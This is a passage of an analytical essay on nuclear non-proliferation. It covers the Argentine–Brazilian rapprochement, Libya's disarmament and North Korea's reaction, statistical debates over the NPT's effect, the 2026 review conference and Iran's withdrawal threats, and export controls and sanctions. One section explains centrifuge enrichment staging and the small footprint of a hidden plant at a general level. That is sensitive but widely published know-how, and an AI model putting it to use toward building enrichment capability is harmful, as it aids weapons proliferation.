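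Late that year the two presidents set up a joint committee to coordinate nuclear policy. In 1987 Alfonsín invited Sarney to see Argentina's once-secret enrichment plant, and the next year Sarney invited Alfonsín to see Brazil's. These visits could not prove that there were no other plants, but each side learned about work it might otherwise have had to guess at. Each step also risked little, much as Jervis had in mind when he suggested splitting a large bargain into small ones.

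Formal checks came later. In November 1990 their successors, Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor de Mello, renounced nuclear tests and promised to draft an agreement on mutual inspection. In 1991 the two countries created a joint agency through which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. The IAEA also inspects both. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

Civilian rule probably made the later steps much easier, though it did not start this process. The new presidents wanted control over projects that their armed forces had run in secret, and opening the plants to foreigners helped them get it. Menem and Collor also wanted better relations with the United States. Neither country had much reason to fear the other, so the example is weak evidence of how hostile rivals would behave. Both countries also continued their research. Brazil still enriches uranium, so mutual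 inspection made its nuclear latency easier to accept but did not remove it.

### Libya's purchases and North Korea's lesson

Libya tried to buy the nuclear technology it could not develop itself. Kincade (1995), in *Nuclear Proliferation*, thought its efforts had nearly stopped as its oil income fell. Within about two years it was receiving centrifuges from a smuggling network run by A. Q. Khan, the metallurgist who had led Pakistan's enrichment programme. Libya ordered parts for 10,000 centrifuges of a more advanced model and also received uranium gas to feed into centrifuges and drawings for a bomb. It had joined the NPT in 1975, but inspectors learned of these purchases only when it admitted to them. By then it had run only a few centrifuges on a small scale and had enriched no uranium.

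Gaddafi's government approached British intelligence in March 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq. In October, American and British officials had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted to an Italian port. Libya announced on 19 December that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and then let American and British teams and the IAEA remove or check the equipment.

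Peace Magazine's *Disarming Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2025) attributes Gaddafi's decision largely to fear of sharing Saddam Hussein's fate. That fear was surely real, but he also had older reasons. Libya had spent years trying to escape sanctions imposed after the 1988 Lockerbie airliner bombing, and had offered to discuss its chemical weapons with American officials in 1999. Its nuclear programme was expensive and had produced nothing usable. The ship's interception then showed that Western governments knew about the supply line. The Iraq war probably made the decision more urgent, but Libya might have made a similar bargain anyway.

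The United States restored trade and in 2006 resumed full diplomatic relations, but Libya received no promise of protection. In March 2011, during an uprising, several NATO members began bombing Gaddafi's forces under a United Nations resolution to protect civilians. Rebels killed Gaddafi that October.

Within days of the first air strikes on Libya, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the United States had used promises of security and better relations to disarm Libya before attacking it. After North Korea's fourth nuclear test, in January 2016, its state news agency cited the fates of Saddam and Gaddafi as reasons to keep nuclear weapons. When American officials spoke in 2018 of a "Libyan model" for North Korean disarmament, Pyongyang reacted angrily, and a vice foreign minister objected that Libya had merely installed some equipment, whereas North Korea already had a deterrent. In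 2022 North Korea passed a law declaring its nuclear status irreversible.

North Korea had already tested nuclear devices in 2006 and 2009, so Gaddafi's fall in 2011 cannot explain why it built the bomb. His fall did give Pyongyang a good argument for refusing to disarm. The comparison is imperfect because Libya had almost no working centrifuges to give up, and it is far from certain that it could have built a weapon by 2011 or escaped attack while trying. But Gaddafi's government had given up its programme and was attacked a little over seven years later by countries that had praised it for doing so. Another ruler in his position would have reason to want more than restored trade in return for disarming.

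### Comparing the six

| Country | Main threat | Protection | How outsiders learned of the work | Domestic change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Soviet Union | No ally, but officers expected American help | Public debate, though many studies were secret | Voters and the ruling party turned against the bomb |
| South Korea | North Korea | American alliance, in doubt after 1970 | Attempts to buy plants, and American intelligence | None before Park suspended the programme |
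| Taiwan | China | American treaty, then only arms sales | Inspectors, then an informer | Little that explains the decision |
| Argentina | None serious | No nuclear protector | Disclosure in 1983, then visits | Civilian rule |
| Brazil | None serious | No nuclear protector | Press reports, official disclosure, then visits | Civilian rule |
| Libya | United States | None | Intelligence on its supplier | None |

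Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan stopped while the countries they feared were still dangerous, so the end of a threat cannot be the general explanation, although it helped in South Africa. Domestic change matters most in Sweden, Argentina and Brazil, where governments had time to reconsider. Kincade argued that decisions inside such countries may explain the slow spread of the bomb at least as well as efforts to deny them technology. That is plausible for Sweden, Argentina and Brazil, but South Korea, Taiwan and Libya stopped under outside pressure, with the same kind of government that had started their programmes.

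In South Korea, Taiwan and Libya, outsiders discovered the weapons work before the country had a bomb, and they controlled something its government badly needed. These cases make detection look more dependable than it is, because a list of countries that stopped early leaves out countries that outsiders failed to stop in time, such as South Africa.

Security guarantees probably cause restraint. The best evidence comes from South Korea and Taiwan, where interest in the bomb grew when the American commitment weakened. The protector can also threaten to withdraw a guarantee, so it is difficult to separate the effect of reassurance from the effect of coercion. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes the superpowers' arrangement with their allies after 1974 as a transaction in which an ally gave up its nuclear ambitions in return for protection.

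Not every state could get a security guarantee in exchange for forgoing the bomb. The United States could hardly have offered to defend Gaddafi, whose main enemy was the United States. Sagan also saw a drawback in guarantees that rest on a threat to use nuclear weapons. They may persuade an ally not to build a bomb, but they also imply that nuclear weapons are useful, which undermines the norm that made it easier for Sweden to refuse them.

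## Has the Non-Proliferation Treaty slowed the spread of the bomb?

Most countries that could have built a bomb never began a programme that outsiders had to stop. Nearly all of them belong to the NPT, and its supporters credit the treaty with their restraint. Sceptics reply that these countries joined because they did not want the bomb in the first place.

### Forecasts and outcomes

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he could see a world in the 1970s in which 15, 20 or 25 had them. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, Danny Bressler's assessment for the American policy institute CSIS, counts only nine today, although dozens of countries now have the money and skills to build a bomb.

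In a 1957 estimate quoted in *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint* (Potter, 2010), American intelligence officials listed ten leading candidates to get the bomb, including Canada, Japan and Sweden, and thought Sweden would probably produce its first weapons in about 1961. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, worried about West Germany and as many as seven other countries, according to *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020): China, India, Japan, Australia, South Africa, Sweden and Israel. Four of these eight eventually got the bomb, as did Pakistan and North Korea, which were not on his list.

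The gap between these forecasts and what happened is a poor measure of the treaty's effect, because the forecasts may have been bad. Potter traces much thinking about proliferation to the assumption that an insecure world drives states to seek the bomb, so that each new programme leads to another. If that assumption was wrong, the forecasts would have failed even without the treaty. Kennedy was also arguing for a test ban, which gave him a reason to stress the danger.

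The dates are more useful than the forecasts. Some are approximate, since several governments hid their first weapons.

| State | First nuclear weapon | Position under the NPT, in force since 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | Armed before the treaty |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | Armed before the treaty |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | Armed before the treaty |
| France | 1960 | Armed before the treaty, joined in 1992 |
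| China | 1964 | Armed before the treaty, joined in 1992 |
| Israel | About 1967 | Armed before the treaty, never joined |
| India | Test in 1974, usable weapons by the late 1980s | Never joined |
| South Africa | 1982 | Joined in 1991, after dismantling its bombs |
| Pakistan | Late 1980s, tests in 1998 | Never joined |
| North Korea | Test in 2006 | Joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 |

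Three of today's nine nuclear states armed themselves after the treaty took effect in 1970: India, Pakistan and North Korea. People often count Israel as a fourth, but it probably assembled its first weapons around the time of the 1967 war, though it has never admitted to having any. South Africa also armed itself after 1970, bringing the total to four, but it no longer has a bomb.

Six states therefore got the bomb in the 25 years before the treaty, about one every four years, and four in the 56 years since, or one every fourteen. The slowdown may have started too early for the treaty to explain all of it. Harald Müller and Andreas Schmidt, whose work Potter describes, found that the share of states with nuclear weapons activities began to fall after 1960. They attribute this partly to a 1961 United Nations resolution, proposed by Ireland, which called for an agreement to stop the spread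 of the bomb. They argue that countries that became independent after the resolution started out with the idea that a good member of the international community did without nuclear weapons. But decolonisation also added dozens of poor countries with no nuclear industry to the total, which would have lowered the share even if nobody's ideas had changed.

According to CSIS, no country has produced nuclear weapons while it was subject to the treaty and its inspections, which supports the case that the treaty has slowed the bomb's spread. North Korea came closest. In 1992 inspectors found that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared, and American intelligence agencies later thought it might have enough for one or two bombs. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002, announced its withdrawal from the treaty the next month and tested a bomb three years later.

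### Who joins a treaty?

Countries that belong to the NPT have sought nuclear weapons much less often than countries outside it, but this proves little about whether the treaty slowed the spread of the bomb.

In a hypothetical world of 100 states, 20 want a bomb and 80 have no interest in one. Half of the 20 will pursue a bomb whether or not they join a treaty against it. Eight of the 20 join the treaty, perhaps to please an ally or to buy reactors, and so do 78 of the 80.

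| | Members | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| States that want a bomb | 8 | 12 |
| States that do not | 78 | 2 |
| States that pursue one | 4 | 6 |
| Share that pursue one | 4 of 86 (5%) | 6 of 14 (43%) |

States outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty are about nine times as likely as members to pursue a bomb, but the treaty has not changed any state's behaviour. The gap is a selection effect, because states that don't want a bomb are more likely to join.

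A treaty that worked would produce much the same table. Suppose membership persuaded two of the four members pursuing a bomb to give up. Then 2 of 86 members, or about 2 per cent, would pursue one, while the figure for outsiders stayed at 43 per cent. An observer with only the totals would see a large gap whether or not the treaty worked, and would probably credit the treaty either way.

Comparing states that want the bomb equally solves this problem. In the first version of the example, 4 of the 8 members that want a bomb pursue one, as do 6 of the 12 outsiders that want one. Both shares are one half, so the apparent effect disappears. In practice, however, nobody knows exactly which states want the bomb.

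Countries do seem to sort themselves in this way. Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar studied when countries joined the NPT between 1968 and 2000. Potter reports that countries joined fairly quickly if they were in safe surroundings or would have found a bomb too difficult or expensive. Countries with more to lose by giving up the option of a bomb tended to join late.

### What can statistics show?

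In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to remove the selection effect from data for 1970 to 2000. Bressler explains their method in a second article, CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*. Fuhrmann and Lupu treated each country in each year as a separate observation and used what scholars know about the country's circumstances to estimate how likely it was to have ratified the treaty by that year. They then paired very similar observations in which one country had joined and the other had not, and compared pursuit of the bomb between members and non-members in this matched sample.

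They estimated that a country outside the treaty had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 per cent for an otherwise similar member. They also found that members were less likely to acquire a weapon.

Matching can account only for differences that the researcher can observe. In the example of the 100 imaginary states, a researcher might be able to see which states have a hostile neighbour but not which ones want a bomb. All 20 states that want a bomb have a hostile neighbour. So do 20 of the other 80, and 19 of these join the treaty. If the researcher compares only the 40 states with hostile neighbours, 4 of 27 members pursue a bomb (15 per cent), against 6 of 13 outsiders (46 per cent). Outsiders now appear about three times as likely as members to pursue a bomb, down from about nine times, so the treaty still seems to work even though it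 has no effect in this example.

Fuhrmann and Lupu used many characteristics, not just one, so their remaining error should be smaller than this. They also found that a hidden influence would have to be quite strong to reverse their result. A weaker one could still have inflated their estimate of the treaty's effect. Such an influence is likely, because governments that want a bomb have strong reason to hide their intentions. The treaty probably lowers the chance that a member seeks the bomb, but by less than these figures suggest.

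Other statistical work is less favourable to the treaty. Of 13 quantitative studies summarised by Fuhrmann and Lupu, six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke, for example, concluded that members were only slightly less likely to pursue weapons, and that the nuclear technology the treaty helps to spread cancelled out this benefit. In earlier work, Bleek found that signing had no effect on whether a country started a weapons programme, but that members which had started one were less likely to finish. Bleek's findings are what one would expect if the treaty works mainly through inspection, since inspectors have little to find until a country starts handling nuclear material.

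The seven less favourable studies do not show that the treaty fails. Only sixteen or seventeen countries are known to have launched weapons programmes, so a real effect could easily be too small to detect statistically. The dates of secret programmes are also uncertain, and Bressler warns that reclassifying a few events can change a study's conclusion. Counting studies for and against the treaty doesn't help much, because the studies all draw on the same few histories.

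Bressler thinks a deeper problem is that it is hard to tell which members the treaty restrains, because they all sign the same document and claim they never wanted a bomb. He describes three kinds of member. The first never wanted one and joined gladly. The second wanted one but joined under pressure from allies, or to get nuclear technology, and then found that inspections and the threat of sanctions kept it from building one. The third joined under one government and regretted it under another. Iran may belong to this third group, since it ratified the treaty in 1970 under the Shah, nine years before the revolution. The treaty restrains only the second and third kinds.

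The ideal test would be to rerun history without the treaty or to assign membership by lot. Since nobody can do either, Bressler suspects that the treaty's effect may be what economists call fundamentally unidentified, meaning that the available data could never separate it from other influences, however many observations there were. He leaves open the possibility that researchers could find something that pushed countries to join but didn't otherwise affect whether they wanted a bomb, which they could use almost like a lottery. A good candidate is hard to think of. An ally's pressure to sign wouldn't qualify, because the same ally would also press the country not to build a bomb.

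Even a reliable estimate would be only indirect evidence about research bans, since the NPT leaves peaceful nuclear research free.

### What governments' decisions suggest

Case histories avoid some of these statistical problems, because historians can use letters and minutes to learn what a government wanted. They mostly treat the treaty as a secondary influence. The political scientist Etel Solingen studied nine countries in East Asia and the Middle East and found that most of those that chose to stay non-nuclear had made that choice before they ratified the treaty. She cites Japan, South Korea and Taiwan as examples.

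South Korea and Taiwan are doubtful examples. South Korea ratified while its engineers were working on a warhead, and American officials were still confronting Taiwan about plutonium years after it ratified in 1970. A decision to stop did not lead either government to sign, and signing did not end the work. These cases therefore weaken Solingen's claim about timing, but they do not suggest that the treaty was powerful.

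Potter found that the treaty was a secondary influence on the decisions of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to give up Soviet warheads. Budjeryn thought it mattered more in Ukraine, because it gave Kyiv a clear route to acceptance. They could both be largely right. Ukraine may have given up the warheads mainly because it feared economic collapse, and the treaty may have determined what it had to sign to get Western help.

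Membership can also change a country over time. The political scientist Maria Rost Rublee found that Japan and Egypt gradually devoted officials and budgets to their treaty commitments, which created a group of people who defended those commitments. Companies that run reactors also have an interest in compliance, because a breach could cut off their fuel. These effects would build up over decades, so comparing countries just before and after they signed would miss them.

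The treaty's influence is easiest to trace in its inspections. They exposed discrepancies in North Korea, and in 2003 they provided much of what the world knew about Iran's hidden plants. But inspectors missed the Iraqi programme before 1991 and a reactor that Syria was building until Israel destroyed it in 2007. Until 1991, inspectors mostly checked whether a government's declarations were correct. Afterwards they also tried to check whether the declarations were complete, and from 1997 the IAEA offered countries an additional agreement that gave inspectors wider access. By 2021, according to CSIS, 133 countries had concluded one. Inspections may also have deterred some governments from ever starting a programme, but such deterrence would have left little evidence.

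### A bargain between superpowers

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) combines two older explanations of the treaty. The first is that the treaty is a grand bargain, in which most countries willingly give up the bomb so long as others do the same. The second is that it is a cartel, through which the states that already have the bomb keep everyone else from getting it.

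Coe and Vaynman argue that voluntary restraint by most countries and coercion of the rest depend on each other. Most countries would prefer a world with few nuclear states, but they will hold back only if they expect someone to stop the few that would build a bomb anyway. Coercing those countries takes money and goodwill, so the superpowers can do it only if there are few of them. In an imaginary world of 100 states, the superpowers would have to coerce ten. If the other 90 lost confidence and began programmes too, enforcement would become impossible.

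The superpowers also had to act together. If the United States forced its allies to give up the bomb while the Soviet Union let its own allies build one, the policy would hurt the United States and help the Soviet Union. In Coe and Vaynman's account, both superpowers changed their minds about proliferation after seeing how difficult their newly nuclear allies, France and China, had become. Coe and Vaynman tested the theory against the negotiation of the treaty and cases in which countries refused to join it or broke its rules, and concluded that the treaty and its enforcement had substantially reduced proliferation.

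The history of the negotiations broadly supports them, though historians dispute the motives. According to Cameron, the Chinese test of 1964 alarmed Washington because the CIA had described China as "near the margin of bare subsistence", and if China could build a bomb, so could many others. American officials feared that India and Egypt would be next and that West Germany could then hardly be expected to hold back. Moscow worried most about Germany. The United States had been planning a fleet of missile ships with crews from several NATO countries, partly to give West Germany a role in nuclear strategy. It let this plan lapse in late 1966. In return, the Soviet Union accepted West German membership of a NATO committee on nuclear planning and stopped asking for treaty wording that would have outlawed existing arrangements for allied forces to deliver American bombs in wartime.

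The historian Leopoldo Nuti, a reviewer in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux 2017), doubts that trouble with France and China was the main cause of the bargain. He thinks the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike the United States mattered more, because it made both sides want to stabilise Europe. He also thinks Moscow cared most about Germany. This is a serious objection to Coe and Vaynman's account of why the bargain began, but a much weaker one to their account of how it worked.

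Enforcement was also uneven. India, Pakistan, Israel, Brazil and South Africa refused to sign when the treaty took effect. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States wanted Pakistan's help. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said his government still objected to the Pakistani nuclear programme but "will now set that aside for the time being". Nuti thinks both superpowers put the wider Cold War first whenever it conflicted with stopping the spread of the bomb.

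If Coe and Vaynman are right, the treaty may restrain outsiders as well as members, because the superpowers put pressure on outsiders too, and an outsider whose neighbours have all signed has less to fear. A comparison between the two groups would then understate the treaty's effect. Fuhrmann and Lupu's figures may therefore overstate what joining does to one country and still miss much of what the whole arrangement does. The effect on outsiders also makes the theory harder to test, because nobody can observe a similar world in which the superpowers did not cooperate.

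The theory is less useful for explaining the years since 1991, when only one superpower remained. France, China, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa joined the treaty in the 1990s, and in 1995 its members agreed to extend it indefinitely. Either the United States could enforce it alone for a time, or most countries had found reasons to keep it that did not depend on enforcement.

### When one bomb led to another

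The superpowers feared that one country's bomb would lead others to build their own, and this did happen. The United States raced to beat a German bomb that turned out not to exist. Stalin ordered a crash programme after Hiroshima. China began its programme in 1955, after American officials had hinted at using nuclear weapons in the Korean War. India, which had lost a border war to China in 1962, exploded a device ten years after China did, and Pakistan followed India.

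The last link, from India to Pakistan, is the clearest. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, Pakistan's leader, launched the weapons programme in January 1972, weeks after India had defeated Pakistan and helped its eastern half become Bangladesh. India had not yet tested a nuclear device, so Bhutto was reacting to the lost war and to the bomb he expected India to build. India's 1974 test made the programme much more urgent. India tested weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan responded with its first test on 28 May.

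The link between China's bomb and India's is weaker. Cameron reports signs that India was moving towards a weapon in 1966, as China continued its tests, and these signs helped persuade the superpowers to settle their differences over the treaty. But Sagan's evidence suggests that the 1974 test had domestic political causes. China's bomb gave India's nuclear scientists a strong argument, which Indira Gandhi accepted when it suited her.

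Other nuclear states do not fit the chain well. Israel mainly feared larger Arab armies, none of which had a nuclear weapon. France and Britain wanted independence from the United States as well as protection from the Soviet Union. South Africa had no nuclear-armed neighbour, although its leaders worried about the Cuban troops in Angola and about the Soviet Union, which armed them.

Many countries that were expected to follow others in building the bomb did not. After China's test, Japan and Australia joined the treaty, while Taiwan and South Korea started weapons programmes but then stopped them. Egypt is perhaps the most surprising case, since it fought Israel in 1967 and 1973. Potter cites Solingen as saying that Egypt gave up its nuclear ambitions in 1971 without any promise of protection from a nuclear power. After North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, neither South Korea nor Japan began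 to build one.

Solingen thinks leaders who depend on foreign trade and investment avoid the bomb because it would drive both away. She doubts that America's promise to defend Japan explains Japan's choice, because Japanese interest in nuclear weapons did not rise when that promise looked less reliable. But interest did grow in South Korea and Taiwan when the American commitment weakened, so her finding may not apply to every ally.

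Governments have often wanted a bomb because a rival had one, but wanting one has seldom been enough to get it. Iraq, Libya, South Korea and Taiwan all sought nuclear weapons and failed to get them. A forecast based only on the number of threatened governments will therefore predict too many nuclear states. Counting only successful programmes will miss most of the governments that sought a bomb in response to a rival's.

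It is uncertain how much the treaty helped to break the chain. China did not join until 1992, and India and Pakistan never have, so the chain continued among countries the treaty did not bind. It stopped where membership began, which could be evidence that the treaty worked, or could be the selection effect again, since countries caught up in a nuclear rivalry are the least likely to sign. Argentina and Brazil stopped while they were still outside the treaty, so rivals can reassure each other without it, at least when neither has much to fear.

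### Threats to leave

The treaty's members meet every five years or so to review it. Their May 2026 conference in New York was the third in a row to end without an agreed final document. The main dispute was over a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that American diplomats insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it, and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites under international safeguards. The drafters also dropped a paragraph on North Korea's weapons, apparently because Russia objected.

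A review conference's failure to agree on a final document is weak evidence about whether the treaty restrains anyone, although the conference president called the third consecutive failure disastrous. Conferences in 1980, 1990 and 2005 also ended without a document, and no country left the treaty as a result. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the last three conferences each broke down over a single regional issue, and thinks such meetings should not concentrate on regional disputes. Members still have the same legal obligations, as UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu pointed out in the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

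Iran's threat to withdraw is more serious. The United States and Israel began a second war against Iran on 28 February 2026, eight months after their first strikes on its nuclear sites. A member of parliament then introduced a bill to leave the treaty (Flatoff 2026, *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*). In September, 130 lawmakers called for withdrawal as soon as possible. They complained that accepting the strictest supervision had brought Iran no security and had helped its enemies choose targets (Tehran Times, *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT*).

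On 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, the head of the Iranian parliament's security committee, said that members would urgently pass a law to withdraw from the treaty once the country's leadership decided on it (Vesti.bg's *Иранският парламент е готов спешно да приеме закон за излизане от ДНЯО* (2026)). The leadership had not decided to withdraw. Rahman Ghahremanpour, an analyst in Tehran, told DW that Iranians had often discussed leaving but that it had never become government policy.

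Iran's threats to leave the treaty may be mainly a way to bargain. Still, a country that never wanted the option of a bomb would gain little by threatening to leave, so the threats suggest that Iran's leaders regard membership as a real limit, or at least know that others do. If Iran did leave, it would be only the second country to do so, and its neighbours' response would be a better test of reactive proliferation than any forecast. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, his country would do the same as soon as possible.

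On Coe and Vaynman's account, the breakdown of cooperation between the great powers is a bigger danger than a failed conference. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns of a three-way arms race with China that would weaken the system American and Russian cooperation once supported. The great powers still share some interests, and at the conference the five recognised nuclear states worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. Russia shielded North Korea from criticism there, but Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО* reports that the Kremlin does not want Iran to leave the treaty.

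## Do export controls, sanctions and military strikes stop a programme or push it on?

Export controls, sanctions and military strikes can delay a weapons programme, but they can also give a government a stronger reason to want a bomb, or teach it to hide its work. Other governments had restricted sales of nuclear equipment to Iran, cut off much of its trade and bombed its plants by the time Iranian politicians threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

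### How a centrifuge enriches uranium

Eleven states pursued nuclear weapons after the treaty opened for signature, and all but South Korea and Taiwan worked on gas centrifuges at some point. To use one, engineers turn uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feed it into a tube spinning at very high speed in a vacuum. Molecules containing uranium 238 are slightly heavier than those containing uranium 235, the isotope a bomb needs, so the spin presses more of the heavier ones against the wall. A slower flow along the tube carries the lighter molecules towards one end and the heavier ones towards the other, and scoops draw off the two streams.

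A single centrifuge processes only milligrams of gas per second and enriches it only slightly. A plant therefore runs many machines side by side to handle more gas, and connects these groups, called stages, in series to enrich it further. In a good early centrifuge, the ratio of light to heavy atoms is about 1.5 times as high in the enriched stream as in the depleted one. Each stage therefore raises the ratio by a factor of roughly 1.225, the square root of 1.5, compared with the gas fed into it. To go from natural uranium to 90 per cent uranium 235, a plant must multiply the ratio by about 1,260, which takes about 35 stages. Gaseous diffusion, an older method, would need more than 3,500 stages because the difference between its two streams is a factor of at most 1.004, rather than 1.5.

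Most of the work comes at the beginning, when the plant has to get rid of the most uranium 238.

| Share of uranium 235 | Typical use | Heavy atoms left for each light atom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | Natural uranium | 140 |
| 3.67% | Power reactors, and Iran's limit under the 2015 agreement | 26 |
| 20% | Research reactors | 4 |
| 60% | Iran's highest level | 0.67 |
| 90% | Bombs | 0.11 |

Enriching natural uranium to 60 per cent removes more than 99 per cent of the uranium-238 that must be removed to make it weapons-grade.

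Centrifuge plants are hard to control for two reasons. A plant that makes reactor fuel can start making bomb material within days by feeding its product back in, because each machine holds only a few grams of gas. A secret plant is also hard to find. It uses about as much electricity per square metre as a restaurant kitchen, roughly a sixtieth of what a diffusion plant needs, and it leaks so little gas that instruments cannot detect the leak from more than a few kilometres away.

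### Can export controls keep the centrifuge from spreading?

The United States tried to restrict centrifuge research just as the crucial information was getting out. Gernot Zippe, who had helped develop the Soviet design as a prisoner, rebuilt it at the University of Virginia and described it in an unclassified report in July 1960. Copies circulated abroad, and the head of Iraq's centrifuge programme later said he got his from an Italian on the original distribution list.

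That same year the secretary of state, Christian Herter, and the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, John McCone, tried to bring West European centrifuge research under secrecy and export controls. According to the National Security Archive, a State Department adviser had warned that countries could use an unclassified centrifuge openly or in secret, and that either would make it harder to stop the spread of the bomb. The German and Dutch programmes were then completely uncontrolled, and Brazil had already bought some machines, according to another of the archive's collections. When Washington classified its own research, Zippe, a leading expert, could no longer work on it because he was a foreigner, so he went back to Germany.

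Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, examined how twenty countries developed centrifuges, along with formerly secret American and British studies. He concluded that nearly all states could now build the basic 1960s centrifuge design without foreign help or any material that exporters could usefully control. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that fourteen countries had acquired centrifuges with very modest staff and technical resources. Australia's programme, for example, began with two people and had no more than six researchers in its first three years.

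Kemp, quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025), estimated that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and cost perhaps $20 million.

Kemp's history is strong evidence that export controls cannot permanently keep the centrifuge from a competent state, but weaker evidence that they make no difference, because many of the builders he describes were in no hurry and some never wanted a bomb. Governments that did want one often looked for a faster way than developing a centrifuge from scratch. Pakistan started with drawings that A. Q. Khan had copied while working for Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company. Iran and Libya bought from Khan. Iraq's centrifuge work made little progress until disaffected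 German engineers joined it. If building a centrifuge from scratch had been quick and easy, these governments would have had less reason to risk relying on foreign designs and help.

Foreign help did not guarantee speed either. Iran received its first drawings and parts in 1987 but did not test a complete chain of 164 machines until April 2006, although it suspended its programme for part of that time. Kemp said in MIT News' *3 Questions* that the remaining difficulty is knowing how to run a research programme, which the governments of Libya and possibly Iraq did not. He acknowledged that technical obstacles can make such weaknesses worse. Export controls may therefore slow badly run programmes most, and those might well have failed anyway.

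Most of the countries that mastered the centrifuge, including Italy and Sweden, did not go on to build nuclear weapons. Kemp thinks they were satisfied with having the ability in case they ever needed it. Kemp also thinks governments should put less effort into controlling equipment and more into addressing the threats and the desire for status that make states want a bomb.

### How competition among sellers spreads technology

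A government can try to buy nuclear equipment instead of building it. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), Eliza Gheorghe argues that the number of willing sellers largely determines how far the bomb spreads. A seller who insists on strict inspections may lose the contract to one with looser requirements. A buyer can also make sellers compete. Gheorghe calculates that a buyer with ten possible suppliers could assemble 210 different groups of four to bid against one another.

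Great powers can prevent this by organising the suppliers into a cartel with common rules. The most important such cartel is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which the United States and the Soviet Union began to set up in 1975 after India's nuclear test. It restricts the sale of plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium from spent fuel. Its members may still sell reactors, because a reactor alone does not give a country usable bomb material.

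To test this, Gheorghe traced the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and plutonium plants, using documents from twenty archives. Sales of enrichment and plutonium plants were largely unrestricted until 1974 and fell sharply afterwards. Seven countries got the bomb between 1945 and 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one between 1991 and 2014.

The timing fits her theory, but there are too few cases to prove it. The NPT had taken effect five years before the suppliers first met, and the same improvement in relations between the superpowers made both arrangements possible. The three countries that got the bomb after 1974 are more informative. South Africa invented its own enrichment process, Pakistan began with stolen designs, and North Korea secretly built its own reactor for making plutonium. None of them bought a finished plant for making bomb material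 on the open market. This suggests that the cartel closed the easiest route but a determined government could still find another.

Gheorghe and Kemp therefore disagree less than they seem to. Controls on sales can slow a country that would rather buy than build, but they work less well as more countries learn to build. Gheorghe also expects them to weaken for political reasons, because a cartel needs consensus, which is easiest to reach when one great power dominates and hardest when several compete. She thinks the world has been moving towards such competition since about 2014, and predicts more proliferation as a result.

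Refusing to sell can also backfire, as the American fuel cut-offs to Argentina and South Africa seem to have done.

### Why successful sanctions are hard to see

Economic sanctions on states that are already building a bomb have a poor record. Pakistan and North Korea got the bomb despite American sanctions. Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that this record is misleading because sanctions work mainly as a threat. A government that depends on the United States expects sanctions if it starts a programme, so it never does. The United States therefore ends up imposing sanctions mostly on governments with little to lose, which are the least likely to give in.

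Suppose that 20 governments want a nuclear bomb, and that 15 of them depend on American trade, fuel or protection. The threat of sanctions persuades 13 of the 15 not to begin. The other two start programmes, as do the five that don't depend on the United States. The United States imposes sanctions on all seven, and one gives up. The policy has stopped 14 of the 20 governments, or 70 per cent, but a historian who counts only the cases in which the United States imposed sanctions will find one success in seven, or 14 per cent.

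South Korea comes close to this pattern, since Park Chung-hee backed down before Washington carried out its threats. A list of sanctions the United States imposed would omit this success. Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea, which pursued nuclear weapons for longer, had much less American trade and no American protection to lose.

A theory of hidden successes is hard to disprove. The United States often protects the countries that depend on it, so they may not want a bomb anyway. Documents showing that a government considered a programme and dropped it for fear of sanctions would support Miller's explanation over this one. So would a fall in the number of dependent countries starting programmes after the threat became more serious. The United States made its threat clearer in 1978, when it required every country buying its nuclear technology to accept inspections at all its nuclear plants,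 including those that other countries had supplied. Even then, the threat depended on Washington's willingness to carry it out, and Washington soon became unwilling to do so in Pakistan's case.

Sanctions already in place can persuade a government to stop its programme only if it believes that stopping would end them. South African and Iraqi leaders doubted this, and Iran has had less reason to believe it since the United States restored sanctions in 2018.

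### Do nuclear power stations lead to bombs?

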